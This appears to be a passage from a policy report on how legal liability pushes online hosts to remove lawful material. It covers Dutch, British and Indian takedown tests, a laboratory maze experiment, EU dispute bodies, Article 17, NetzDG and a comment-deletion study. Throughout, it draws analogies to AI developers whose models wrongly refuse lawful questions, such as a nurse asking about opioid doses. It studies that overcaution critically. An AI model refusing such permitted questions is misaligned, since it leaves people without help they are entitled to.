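Urban and colleagues often had to guess whether a complaint was justified. Other researchers avoided this problem by sending hosts flawed complaints of their own, and most of the hosts they tested took down lawful material. Fiala and Husovec later recreated the hosts' decision in a laboratory and tested a remedy, an outside body that can overrule the host. The European Union now has such bodies, but their powers are weaker than those of the one in the experiment.

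### A Dutch classic and an English one

In 2004 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom opened accounts with ten internet providers and published on each an 1871 text by Multatuli, one of the country's most famous authors. Multatuli died in 1887, so the copyright had long expired. The opening line gave the date, and a note at the end identified the text as public domain. The group then complained to each provider from a free Hotmail address, posing as a society that owned the copyright. Under the EU's e-commerce directive, a host that knew of apparently illegal material lost its protection from liability unless it acted quickly.

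Nas (2004) reports in *The Multatuli Project* that seven of the ten providers removed the text. Yourhosting did so within three hours and told the complainant it was waiving its usual demand for written proof. iFast first sent the complainant its customer's address, phone number and year of birth, which nobody had requested. Planet Internet and Demon required the complainant to fill in a questionnaire. The group returned it with a false address, the phone number of Rotterdam's city hall and no new evidence. Both providers then gave the customer 48 hours to take the page down.

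XS4ALL was the only host to reject the complaint because the claim was false. Its lawyer pointed out when Multatuli had died. The company had spent years in court against Scientology over a customer's web page. UPC kept the page up because it distrusted the complainant's Hotmail address. Freeler sent only automatic replies.

The group had decided that the customer would never answer, because it wanted to see what the providers would do on their own. This probably raised the number of removals. Active24 told the complainant that it couldn't judge copyright claims and that, if the customer claimed to have permission, the complainant should go to the police or to court. It heard nothing from the customer and removed the page three days later. A host may reasonably take silence as a sign that a complaint is correct, although Yourhosting allowed only three hours for an answer.

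Researchers at Oxford ran a smaller test in 2003. They posted a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* online, then complained about it in the name of an invented John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. Ahlert (2004) reports in *How Liberty was lost on the internet* that a major British host took the chapter down almost immediately, while an American one asked detailed questions. According to EDRi's *Study* (2004), the American host would remove the page only if the complainant supplied accurate information under penalty of perjury, wording that comes from section 512, and the researchers took the complaint no further.

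Nas found no sign that the American host had looked at the page. Someone willing to swear falsely might therefore have succeeded, as Bits of Freedom did with the Dutch questionnaires. Requiring a sworn statement may discourage some false complaints, but it doesn't help a host recognize the ones it still receives.

### Seven companies in India

Indian law is particularly relevant to liability shields for AI developers because it made a host's immunity depend on "due diligence". Rules issued in April 2011 required hosts to disable prohibited material within 36 hours of a complaint. This included anything "disparaging" or related to gambling, and the rules defined neither term.

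Dara (2011), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, sent deliberately flawed complaints to seven prominent online companies and withheld their names.

| Company | Target of the complaint | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A, a search engine | Three websites about gambling | A denied that the rules covered search engines, then removed every page of all three sites |
| B, a news site | One reader's comment on a campaign for a new Indian state | B removed all 15 comments under the article |
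| C, a news site | One reader's comment in favor of legal gambling | C removed it and seven others |
| D, a web portal | The same three websites | D rejected the complaint, but the links disappeared |
| E, a search engine | The same three websites | E's Indian office denied responsibility, but the links disappeared after seven days |
| F, a shopping site | Diapers that could give babies a rash | F rejected the complaint as frivolous |
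| G, a news site | Two readers' comments, one of them written by Dara | G removed both within 12 days |

Dara counts six of the seven as having removed too much. Perhaps only five chose to, because D may have used E's search engine and lost the links when E removed them.

Some companies removed far more than the complaint covered. Company A dropped whole websites with more than 2,000 pages each, including one that only explained the mathematics of gambling. Company B deleted 14 comments that nobody had complained about.

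The rules contributed to the deletions along with the companies' caution, because they prohibited a lot of lawful speech. Two of the three websites offered online gambling, which may have been illegal in India, and a company that read the rules literally had good reason to delete a comment in favor of gambling. But the rules don't explain B's extra deletions.

Dara also complained about one of C's own articles on gambling. C defended the article as a viewpoint on a public issue, although it had deleted readers' comments on the same subject. Balkin expects publishers to defend their own material more readily than the speech of strangers. However, the removal rules didn't apply to C's own articles, which could also explain the difference.

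F was the only company that kept everything Dara complained about, and the only one that would have lost sales by removing it. This fits Wu's view that a site which earns money from each listing has more reason to resist complaints, though the complaint about diaper rash was also the silliest of the seven.

### How far the field tests go

The three tests covered only 19 hosts, and the latest was in 2011. India has since replaced the rules that Dara tested, as Tech Policy Press' *How X's Failed Legal Challenge Reshapes Free Speech and State Power* notes. None of the researchers reports choosing hosts at random. Even if the ten Dutch providers had been a random sample, the share of all Dutch providers willing to remove the text could have been from about 35% to 93%.

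The Dutch figure of 70% is the share of false complaints that hosts honored, which is neither a false-positive rate nor a wrongful share. If one lawful page in 10,000 attracted a false complaint and hosts honored 70% of those complaints, the false-positive rate would be only 0.007%. The wrongful share would depend on how many justified complaints the hosts also received, which the tests didn't measure.

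The tests also lacked a comparison group of hosts that faced no liability. A host with full immunity might still delete a customer's page to avoid an argument, so some of the removals may have had little to do with the law.

### Mazes in place of legal judgments

Fiala and Husovec studied hosts' decisions in a laboratory, where they could set the penalties themselves. They ran the experiment at Tilburg University in 2018 and 2019 with 148 social science students, and the instructions never mentioned websites or copyright. One student in each pair played the host and had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a path through it. A "yes" stood for removing material and a "no" for leaving it up. The other student played the creator and had 30 seconds with the same maze, because creators usually know their own work better than hosts do. About half the mazes had a path, and for those mazes removal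 was the right answer. The students swapped roles after every five mazes.

Both players started each round with 10 tokens, worth €2. A removal cost the creator 4 tokens, whether or not it was correct, and cost the host nothing. Each time the host wrongly left material up, its chance of losing everything it had earned over the five rounds rose by ten percentage points, reaching 50% after five such mistakes.

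Removal was therefore the safe choice even for a fairly confident host. Suppose a host was 90% sure that a maze had no path. If it left the material up, there was a 10% chance that it was adding ten points to its risk of losing about 50 tokens, for an expected cost of

0.10 × 0.10 × 50 = 0.5 tokens.

A host that removed the material lost nothing unless the creator protested. Protesting cost the creator 2 tokens, and the computer passed on only a quarter of protests, to imitate hosts that ignore most objections. When a protest got through, the host lost 1 token and could reverse its decision. Even if hosts had always given in, a creator who protested would have finished the round with 5 tokens on average, compared with 6 for accepting the removal.

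The host's position resembles that of an AI developer whose shield depends on whether harmful material got through. It is much less like that of a developer with document-based immunity under the RISE Act or SB 3444.

All the students played 15 rounds of this basic game. In the next 15 rounds, the hosts who kept playing it made the wrong decision 42% of the time, and 72% of their errors were removals. They removed about 57% of the material that should have stayed up (their false-positive rate), and about 46% of their removals were wrongful. Neither figure would apply to a real platform, where far less than half of the material is unlawful.

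Hosts had been wrong only 28% of the time in the first 15 rounds, and 59% of their errors had been wrongful removals. Fiala and Husovec conclude that the students learned to play safe. Harder mazes may also have contributed. When other students later tried the mazes, a majority could solve seven of the first 15 but only three of the last 15.

Every host faced the same risk of losing its earnings, so the experiment doesn't show how many fewer removals a milder penalty would have produced. That comparison would have been the most useful one for AI liability shields.

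### An outside body that can overrule the host

In the second half of the experiment, 76 of the students played a version with a dispute body run by the computer. If a protest failed, the creator could pay 5 tokens to take the case to this body. If the creator won, the host had to reverse its decision and pay the creator 8 tokens, enough to cover the fee and the protest with 1 token left over. A creator who lost finished the round 1 token in debt. Fighting a removal was therefore worthwhile only if the creator was at least 58% sure the host was wrong, assuming the host wouldn't back down first.

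| | Basic game | With the dispute body |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hosts' first decisions that were wrong | 42% | 37% |
| Share of those errors that were removals | 72% | 50% |
| Removals that creators protested | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |
| Host's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

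The threat of being overruled made hosts less biased but hardly more accurate. Wrong first decisions fell from 42% to 37%, a difference small enough to be chance. Hosts wrongly removed less, but they also missed about 38% of the material they should have removed, compared with 26% in the basic game. That increase narrowly missed statistical significance. A developer under similar pressure might answer more questions from nurses, but also more from people planning to poison someone.

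The share of first decisions that hosts got right rose from 61% to 74% on the easier mazes but stayed at about 55% on the harder ones. A penalty can't help someone find a path they are unable to see in 15 seconds, just as it can't help a developer tell from a typed question alone whether the user is a nurse.

Most of the improvement in final outcomes came from creators' complaints. Of the 97 disputes that remained after a protest, creators took 90 to the outside body and won 58. These rulings raised the share of correct outcomes from 64% to 75%, or 11 of the 17 percentage points gained.

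Fiala and Husovec programmed the body never to make a mistake. If it had been wrong in a fifth of its cases and everyone had otherwise behaved the same, about 72% of outcomes would still have been correct. But an unreliable body might have discouraged creators from complaining, so the share could have been lower.

The dispute body mostly moved money from hosts to creators. Total earnings fell slightly, but the drop could easily be chance. Nobody in the game represented the victims of unlawful material or viewers who lose access to lawful videos, so total earnings are a poor measure of the benefit to society.

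### Dispute bodies in the European Union

Fiala and Husovec published the experiment while the EU was preparing its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The proposal they discuss would have let outside bodies issue binding decisions. The final law lets users take disputes to certified bodies, but platforms don't have to follow those bodies' decisions.

One such body, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other platforms. It decides whether a platform followed its own rules, which may prohibit lawful material, so a removal it upholds can still be over-removal in the sense used here.

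Appeals Centre Europe overturned the platform in 77% of the 1,565 decisions it made up to August 2025, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). But about two-thirds of those reversals were default decisions, which the center makes in the user's favor when a platform fails to send it the disputed material. Where it reviewed the material, it overturned the platform about 52% of the time.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, so the two periods overlap. Of more than 10,200 decisions, 72% were defaults, mostly about suspended accounts. The results of the remaining cases depended on the type of dispute.

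| What the platform had done | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Removed content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Left content up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All cases | 2,907 | 59% |

These percentages don't show how often platforms make mistakes, because people mainly dispute decisions they think are wrong. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested through internal complaint systems. Those decisions are also a selected group, though a much larger one.

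Some of the center's cases resemble the nurse's problem. In April 2025 a user in Cyprus disputed Facebook's suspension of a group under its rules on restricted goods. The center found that an exception for discussing the medical merits of prescription drugs should have protected the group, and Facebook restored it. In the later period, the center reviewed 100 removals under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services and overturned 65, its highest overturn rate for removed content.

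Overall, though, about 1,300 of the center's reviewed decisions favored removing content, while only about 300 favored restoring it. Euronews (2026) presented the results as evidence that platforms were failing to enforce their rules against hate speech. In the experiment, only creators could complain, and they almost never challenged a decision in their favor. In Europe, people who want someone else's post removed can also complain, and they brought 39% of the eligible disputes. Only 16% came from people trying to restore their own content, and most of the rest were about suspended accounts.

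Platforms also have less reason to avoid mistakes than the hosts in the experiment. Those hosts paid only when they lost, but Appeals Centre Europe charges platforms for every dispute it decides. Platforms can also ignore its rulings, and the center says it still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry them out. We therefore can't tell from the European results whether the remedy in the experiment would work on real platforms.

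### Who would complain about a refusal

A dispute body for AI refusals would work only if people complained, and the nurse has little reason to. The center took an average of 65 days to reach a decision, even longer than the counter-notice process under section 512, so a favorable ruling would come far too late for the patient. Making complaints free wouldn't change this much, because the nurse is deterred mainly by the time it takes to complain.

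Fiala and Husovec add that people may expect the company to ignore them or worry that it will retaliate. The dispute body in the experiment addressed only the first concern. Fear could matter more to someone who has just asked a chatbot how much of an opioid would kill a patient, because to dispute the refusal they would have to give their name and repeat the question to a stranger.

People complain more readily when they have something to get back. A 2020 report by the French culture ministry, summarized by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, looked at people who shared music or videos online. Of those who had had an upload blocked, 58% had challenged the most recent block, and 56% of the challenges succeeded. These users wanted a particular upload restored, while a nurse whose question an AI refuses to answer has nothing to get back.

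Businesses would be more likely to complain. A company that sells dosing software to hospitals might see a model refuse the same question hundreds of times. It would have records to prove it and could threaten to buy from another developer. If its complaint succeeded, every nurse who used the software would benefit.

Complaints about harmful answers would often come from campaign groups or from people with more at stake than users who were wrongly refused, such as the family of someone who was poisoned. A certifier that judged a model by complaints could therefore conclude that the model refused too little, even if most of its errors were wrongful refusals.

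## Immunity for best efforts in European copyright law

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive is the platform law that most closely resembles a diligence-conditioned shield. A platform is liable for infringing material its users upload unless it proves it made "best efforts" to license the material and, failing that, to keep it off the site. Article 17 also forbids platforms from blocking lawful uploads, but a platform that breaks this rule keeps its immunity. In the months after Germany's version took effect, platforms visibly extended their filters but did little to protect users from wrongful blocks.

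### How a platform earns the immunity

Under section 512, an American service can wait for a complaint before it removes anything. Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive requires European platforms to act sooner. It treats services such as YouTube as if they had published their users' uploads themselves, so they need the copyright owners' permission. A platform without permission is liable unless it can show that it made best efforts to get permission and to keep out the specific works that owners had told it about. It must also show that it acted quickly on complaints and tried to stop anyone from posting the same work again.

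For example, once a studio has given a platform a copy of its film, the platform has to look for the film in new uploads, including critics' reviews.

The platform's efforts to keep works off its service must meet "high industry standards of professional diligence". Under the directive's preamble, courts should consider what a diligent operator would have done, given industry best practice. In *Towards more effectiveness of copyright law on online content sharing platforms*, a report for the French culture ministry, Mochon and Humbert (2020) concluded that the benchmark for audio and video platforms would now be fingerprinting, the technique behind YouTube's Content ID. Small American services had feared such a standard.

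Courts must take proportionality into account by considering the type, audience and size of the service, the kind of works its users upload, and whether suitable tools exist and what they cost. A platform that has operated in the EU for less than three years and has an annual turnover below €10 million only has to seek licenses and respond to complaints. If it attracts more than 5 million visitors a month, it must also try to prevent repeat uploads.

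These factors spare small platforms some expense, but they make the standard harder to predict. A medium-sized platform can't look up whether its filter is good enough, and it faces full copyright liability if it guesses wrong, so it may well filter more than the law requires.

Whether Article 17 increased the pressure to block depends on the earlier law. Some European courts had treated these platforms as hosts, which kept their immunity if they removed material after a complaint. Article 17 gives platforms more reason to block uploads in advance than that rule did, but less than direct liability with no defense would. An American AI developer starts from negligence law, which is milder than direct liability but less protective than the old European rule for hosts.

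### The rule against blocking lawful uploads

Under Article 17, cooperation between platforms and copyright owners "shall not result in" the blocking of lawful uploads. Users must be able to rely on the copyright exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. On paper, this rule is stricter than the duty to block, because it requires a result, not just best efforts.

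Platforms must also run a fast complaint system. Copyright owners have to justify their requests to block or remove an upload, and a person has to review any decision to do so. Users can then go to an impartial outside body or to court.

But the immunity depends only on the platform's efforts to license, block and remove. If the platform misses a pirated film, the studio can sue for damages and argue that the filter was too weak. If it wrongly blocks the critic, the studio gains no new claim, and the critic has probably lost too little to justify a lawsuit. A stricter filter can therefore make the platform's immunity more secure, while the extra wrongful blocks don't put it at risk.

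### What the EU's highest court decided

Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul Article 17. It argued that the law seriously interfered with free expression because algorithms would screen uploads before anyone had seen them and would block some lawful ones.

In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU agreed that Article 17 restricts free expression but held that the restriction is lawful. The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) highlights the court's remark that platforms currently seem to have no valid alternative to automatic filtering. However, the law's safeguards rule out filters that block lawful material at upload. The court said that a filter that "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" would violate free expression.

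That condition is hard to meet. Brieske and Peukert report in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?* (2022) that the European Commission and the court's adviser, Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, had accepted that no available technology could determine reliably enough whether an upload was lawful. A fingerprint can establish that the critic's clip comes from the film, but not whether the review justifies using it.

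The Commission and the Advocate General proposed similar solutions, in which filters would block only "manifestly" infringing uploads, such as a complete film, and let doubtful ones through. Software could sort uploads by their length, the proportion that matched a protected work and how much the user had changed that work.

The Commission's non-binding 2021 guidance turned this into a pair of rebuttable presumptions, which the European Audiovisual Observatory summarizes. A platform would normally be presumed to have made best efforts if it left up doubtful material, but not if it ignored information from copyright owners. Owners could also "earmark" valuable material, such as unreleased films or recent sports highlights, and a platform that disregarded the earmark would be presumed not to have made best efforts even if the upload was doubtful. The Advocate General objected that an owner's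 claim of serious economic harm isn't enough to justify blocking a doubtful upload.

The French government had wanted platforms to block first and correct mistakes afterward. Mochon and Goin (2021) argued in *Content recognition tools on digital sharing platforms* that a wrongly blocked upload can be restored after a complaint, while a pirated copy can spread beyond anyone's control. They added that fingerprinting rarely misidentifies a work and that film companies often tolerate extracts of several minutes.

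The point about accuracy doesn't help the critic, since the filter would correctly identify the film but still block a lawful use of it. The argument about delay is stronger, but a review of a new film loses much of its value within days. COMMUNIA, a European advocacy group, reported that Marco Giorello, head of the Commission's copyright unit, rejected the French reading at the event presenting the report. Axel Voss, who had steered the directive through the European Parliament, also said that platforms had to let lawful adaptations through. The court's later condition on filters is closer to their view than to France's.

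### Germany's presumption for short clips

Germany put the protection for doubtful uploads into law. Since August 2021, platforms there must presume that an upload is lawful if it meets three conditions:

1. It uses less than half of any protected work, although it may use a whole image.
2. It combines that work with other material.
3. It makes only "minor" use of the work, or the user flags the use as legally authorized.

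A use is minor if it earns little or no money and stays within 15 seconds of video or audio, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes of an image. The critic's 20-second clip is five seconds too long. When the filter detects the clip, the platform must tell the critic and let them flag it as lawful. If the critic does so, the review goes online.

The platform then informs the studio, which can complain. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Germany attempts to square the circle in its implementation of Article 17* (2021) explains that the upload stays online until a person has reviewed the complaint, and the platform must decide within a week. But a trusted copyright owner can use what lawyers call a "red button". After having a person check the upload, the owner can declare that it is unlawful and substantially harms sales, and the platform must then block it until the dispute ends. Users who repeatedly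 flag material wrongly lose the option for a time, as do owners who misuse the button.

Mochon and Goin opposed an earlier German draft with higher limits, including 20 seconds of video and 1,000 characters of text. They pointed out that one of Louise Glück's best-known poems has about 550 characters, and that 20 seconds is a much larger part of a pop song than of a Mahler symphony. The final law meets the objection about the poem, because the presumption covers only uses of less than half of it. But the same 15-second limit still applies to the song and the symphony.

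Their economic objection was stronger. The internet provider Free had paid €50 million for the right to show French football clips of up to 60 seconds, so short extracts can be very valuable. The basic TikTok video lasted 15 seconds. If platforms could host such clips without risking liability, they would have less reason to pay for licenses. This objection is specific to copyright, since there is no licensing market for answers to questions about opioid doses.

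Mochon and Goin also doubted that users would flag their uploads accurately. In a survey for Hadopi, then France's online copyright agency, two-thirds of internet users thought naming the author was enough to make sharing lawful.

Software can easily apply Germany's limits because it only has to count seconds and characters, but the length of a question about opioids doesn't indicate who is asking it. Relying on users' flags would also be riskier in a chatbot. A studio can have a wrongly flagged clip removed within a week or so, but a developer can't take back an answer given to a poisoner who falsely claimed to be a nurse.

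### How often uploaders win disputes

The French survey published in 2020 shows how filters affected ordinary users before Article 17 applied. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's summary, 33% of French internet users over 15 had shared other people's audio or video, and 13% of those users said platforms had blocked at least one of their uploads.

YouTube publishes much larger numbers for Content ID. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* (June 2026) reports 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, up 14% from 2024. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them. The table compares these disputes with the French users' challenges.

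| | French survey | Content ID, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blocks or claims that users disputed | 58% | 0.51% |
| Disputes that users won | 56% | 67% |
| Wins as a share of all blocks or claims | 32% | 0.35% |

The two sources differ so much partly because they count different things. The French survey asked people about their last blocked upload. In more than 90% of claims on YouTube, copyright owners left the video up and collected the advertising revenue, so an uploader who earns nothing from advertising has little reason to object. Uploaders appealed 9.9% of the removals that owners requested through YouTube's ordinary complaint form.

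The last row of the table is the true wrongful share only if users disputed every mistaken block and won only when they were right, and neither assumption is safe. As with Europe's dispute bodies, people choose which decisions to contest. If the undisputed Content ID claims were wrong as often as the disputed ones, the wrongful share would be 67% rather than 0.35%. The true figure could be almost anywhere in between, though probably much nearer the lower end.

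Some users also win disputes without being right. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* explains that uploaders typically win because the claimant drops the claim or doesn't reply in time. In 2025, uploaders who appealed after a claimant had rejected their dispute won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the final stage, where YouTube restores the video unless the owner goes to court, and owners sued over fewer than 1% of them. Most of the other claims at that stage may have been weak, or owners may not have sued because a lawsuit costs more than a video is worth.

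Supporters and critics of filters read the French survey differently. COMMUNIA calculated from it that more than 700,000 people had had an upload blocked without justification. Mochon and Goin took it as evidence that complaints work, since about a third of the blocked uploads were restored. They also wrote that no quantitative evidence supported fears of over-blocking. That is hard to accept when about a third of the blocks were reversed, even though a reversal doesn't always mean the block was wrong, because owners sometimes allow uploads that no copyright exception covers.

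Neither source gives a false-positive rate. The French figures come from a report submitted in November 2019, well before any platform had to comply with Article 17. YouTube's totals are worldwide, so they don't isolate the effect of European law either.

### What changed after the national laws took effect

Few studies have looked at what platforms did once Article 17 applied. In the most useful one, Brieske and Peukert compared the German-language rules and help pages of seven platforms, and the English pages of an eighth, at four points between July and November 2021. They collected 514 documents and checked them against six duties in the German law.

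They found few changes, and most of those concerned blocking. TikTok set up a form that let copyright owners ask it to keep their works off the site. The form produced an error message in August but worked by November. YouTube offered every user its tool for finding copies of videos. Only Twitter had no sign of a filter.

The protections for users hardly changed. No platform clearly offered users a way to flag an upload as lawful before the filter blocked it. Facebook let users assert that a use was authorized, but only after it had removed the material. By late November, no platform had fully met all six duties. Facebook came closest, fully meeting two and partly meeting the other four.

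Brieske and Peukert think unequal penalties may explain the pattern. A platform that blocks too little can owe damages to copyright owners, while one that repeatedly blocks lawful uploads risks only a court order to stop, which only user associations can request. A liability shield for AI developers could fail in the same way if it required them both to prevent misuse and to answer lawful questions, but they lost protection only for failing to prevent misuse.

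The study does not establish that the penalties caused the difference. The duty to filter came from the EU-wide directive, while the option to flag uploads came from German law. A global company therefore had good reason to build filters and wait on flagging, especially while Poland's challenge was still before the court. The researchers also read only public pages and uploaded no test videos, so they could have missed options that platforms offered without advertising them.

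*Assessment of technical measures for identifying protected works and objects* (2023), by the French media regulator Arcom, covers the first year of the rules in France. It draws on questionnaires, the platforms' transparency reports and copyright owners' ratings of the tools. Owners notice when a filter misses their work but have little reason to notice when it blocks a lawful parody.

Arcom later asked to test the filters at Meta and Pinterest. TorrentFreak's *Meta Denied Regulator’s Request to Test Rights Manager’s Effectiveness* reports that both companies refused and that private agreements with copyright owners took priority over the regulator's legal powers.

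Outsiders can run some tests without permission. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, uploaded several thousand private videos to YouTube to see which Content ID would claim. They found that the technology was advanced and looked for the causes of error in the institutional arrangements around it. But a single audit can't show what a law changed, because it has no earlier results for comparison.

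Erickson and Kretschmer's older study of 1,839 music parodies uploaded to YouTube in 2012 could supply the comparison. Within four years, 40.8% of the parodies had disappeared, about a third of them because of copyright complaints (roughly 13% of the sample). Article 17 expressly protects parody. If researchers followed a similar set of parodies from 2022 onward, they could at least see whether copyright removals had become more or less common, although YouTube's filters have changed in other ways since 2012.

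## Higher penalties for leaving content up in Germany's NetzDG and the US FOSTA

Germany's NetzDG threatened large platforms with heavy fines if they left illegal posts up. FOSTA, a US law, exposed websites to prosecution and lawsuits over ads for prostitution and sex trafficking. Critics cite both laws as proof that penalizing platforms only for leaving content up suppresses lawful speech. The best-known statistic about NetzDG makes the German evidence look much stronger than it is. FOSTA probably deprived people of lawful services, because at least one large company closed whole sections of its site, but a federal seizure in the same month makes the law's wider effects hard to isolate.

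### What NetzDG punished

NetzDG took full effect in January 2018 and applied to social networks with more than two million users in Germany. *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law* (Tworek and Leerssen, 2019) explains that the law made platforms enforce about 20 existing speech crimes, including incitement to hatred, insult and the use of banned symbols, and created no new ones. After a complaint, a platform had 24 hours to remove a "manifestly unlawful" post and usually seven days to remove any other illegal post. The maximum fine was €50 million.

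Under NetzDG, only a systematic failure could lead to a fine. Griffin points out in *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech* that the authorities could not fine a platform for one wrong decision or one missed deadline. Copyright law is harsher in this respect.

NetzDG contained no express penalty for removing lawful posts. In *Evaluation des NetzDG*, which the justice ministry commissioned to assess its own law, Eifert, von Landenberg-Roberg and colleagues (2020) argue that the general wording covered such removals too, because a platform that systematically removes lawful posts isn't running the complaints procedure the law required. They conclude that the law itself gave platforms no extra reason to remove posts in doubtful cases. However, the ministry's guidelines on fines discussed only the failure to remove illegal posts, so a company lawyer who read them would probably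 have worried much more about leaving posts up.

Platforms already had a slight reason to remove too much content, according to Eifert and colleagues. A hateful post that stays up can embarrass the company for months, but the public hears about a wrongful removal only if the poster complains loudly enough.

Griffin reports that by 2021 the authorities had fined Facebook twice, once for steering users away from the NetzDG complaint form and once for leaving complaints out of its public reports. Neither fine was for leaving up too many posts, so the threat of a €50 million fine may have seemed fairly remote. That year, legislators gave users a right to challenge removals, and Germany's highest civil court held that parts of Facebook's terms did not adequately protect users' free expression.

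### How many complaints led to removals

NetzDG required platforms to publish figures every six months. The table shows the share of reported items or complaints that led to removal or blocking in Germany.

| | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First half of 2018 | 21.2% | 24.1% | 10.8% |
| First half of 2019 | 31.8% | 23.4% | 9.4% |
| First half of 2023 | 13.1% | 16.0% | – |

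The 2018 figures come from HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute. It reports 27.1% for YouTube, but its own counts (58,297 of 241,827 items) give 24.1%. The 2019 figures come from Eifert and colleagues, and the 2023 figures come from The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024).

Google's search engine, by contrast, granted almost every copyright request. *Germany's NetzDG* (Counter Extremism Project, 2019) concluded from the first reports that the law had not forced platforms into a "take down, ask later" approach. That seems right. One reason may be that platforms could not be fined for a single mistake under NetzDG. Another is that anyone could complain, so many complaints were probably baseless.

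A platform that rejects most complaints can still remove a lot of lawful speech. Suppose users complain about 1,000 posts, of which 50 are illegal, and the platform removes 150. It has rejected 85% of the complaints, but at least 100 of the posts it removed were lawful. Nobody knows how many NetzDG complaints were justified. Griffin notes that researchers have used the same removal rates to argue both for and against over-removal. Eifert and colleagues could not settle the question because they had no individual decisions to review. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, considered the reports an unsuitable basis for developing the law further.

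The figures also combine removals under German law with removals under the platforms' own rules. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter first checked each reported post against their own rules and considered German law only if the post passed. Most of the removals in Google's report were for breaches of its own rules. Tworek and Leerssen suggest that NetzDG's main effect may have been to make platforms enforce those rules faster and more consistently in Germany.

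Some details of the procedure are more worrying than the totals. In the first half of 2018, Google needed more information from complainants 2,380 times but never contacted the person who posted the material. It explained that most complaints remained unsubstantiated even after it asked for details. The companies also disagreed about which posts were obviously illegal. One told Eifert and colleagues that the share was 95%, and another said 8.69%. A company unsure which deadline applies may well treat every case as urgent. YouTube made 93% of its removals within 24 hours.

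NetzDG responded to a real problem. Before it took effect, investigators working for the German government reported 200 illegal posts to each of three companies. Facebook removed 39% of them, YouTube 90% and Twitter 1%, according to the Counter Extremism Project. Some of the later removals were therefore what legislators wanted. In a 2020 investigation that Griffin cites, platforms still often left up clearly illegal posts after complaints.

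### The claim that 99.7% of deleted comments were lawful

The most striking evidence against NetzDG comes from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. Its researchers chose the ten largest Facebook pages and ten largest YouTube channels of national media and politicians in each of Germany, France and Sweden, with some exceptions for inactive pages and closed comment sections. Their software checked these pages every eight or ten minutes for two weeks in each country in June and July 2023, and found that 43,497 of 1,276,731 comments disappeared.

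Legal experts then judged whether the deleted comments broke their own country's criminal laws on speech. They examined random samples of 1,000 deleted comments for each platform in Germany and France, and all 1,624 deleted comments from Sweden. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| | Comments deleted | Lawful share of deleted comments | Lawful deletions as a share of all comments |
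|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% | 0.58% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% | 11.33% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% | 0.44% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% | 3.85% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% | 1.10% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% | 6.33% |

Mchangama (2024) argues in *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden* that the German results suggest excessive caution, possibly because of the fines. Mchangama runs the think tank that produced the study, but the study itself states that it cannot establish a link to NetzDG.

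The lawful shares are wrongful shares (the percentage of deleted comments that were lawful), not false-positive rates (the percentage of lawful comments that were deleted), and they depend heavily on how many illegal comments people post. In each of two hypothetical countries, users post 100,000 lawful comments, and moderators delete 4% of those and half of the illegal ones. If users in the first country also post 100 illegal comments, 98.8% of the deleted comments will be lawful. If users in the second post 460, the share will be 94.6%. These shares nearly match those for German and Swedish YouTube, even though moderators in the two hypothetical countries are equally strict.

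The last column of the table is a better guide to strictness, because it is close to the false-positive rate if every deletion of a lawful comment counts as an error. On Facebook, that figure was about half as high in Germany as in France, which had no equivalent of NetzDG in force. Germany had the highest figure on YouTube, but NetzDG applied to both platforms, so fear of its fines can't easily explain why German deletions were so much more common on YouTube than on Facebook.

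Sweden also lacked such a law, and its lawful shares were only four or five percentage points lower than Germany's. Denmark had no such law either, yet an earlier study of five Danish media pages on Facebook found that 98.9% of deleted comments were lawful, the same share as on German YouTube. The Danish result is even harder to reconcile with Mchangama's explanation.

The countries differed in other ways. Police killed a 17-year-old during the French data collection, and the angry debate that followed may have produced more illegal comments and so lowered the lawful share. France also criminalizes some speech that Sweden allows. Several large media companies in Sweden had closed their YouTube comment sections, so the researchers substituted smaller and often more partisan outlets.

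The study also couldn't identify who had deleted a comment. It could have been the platform, the owner of the page or the person who wrote it. A commenter who fixes a typo by deleting a comment and posting it again adds one lawful deletion to the total. Mchangama responds that Meta found nearly 95% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. But that figure covers only Meta's own decisions, so it can't show how many comments page owners or users deleted. It also fits awkwardly with an explanation based on NetzDG, whose deadlines began when a user complained. (The law may still have had an indirect effect. Eifert and colleagues think it may have led platforms to tighten their house rules.)

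A page owner could also reasonably delete many of the lawful comments. Spam made up 29.5% of the deletions on Swedish Facebook. On German YouTube, one commenter hoped that climate activists would block the road while another person lay critically injured in an ambulance. The researchers classified that comment as derogatory but lawful. But they classified more than 80% of the German deletions as ordinary opinions, which spam can't account for. Losing so many ordinary opinions is a reasonable cause for concern, whoever was responsible.

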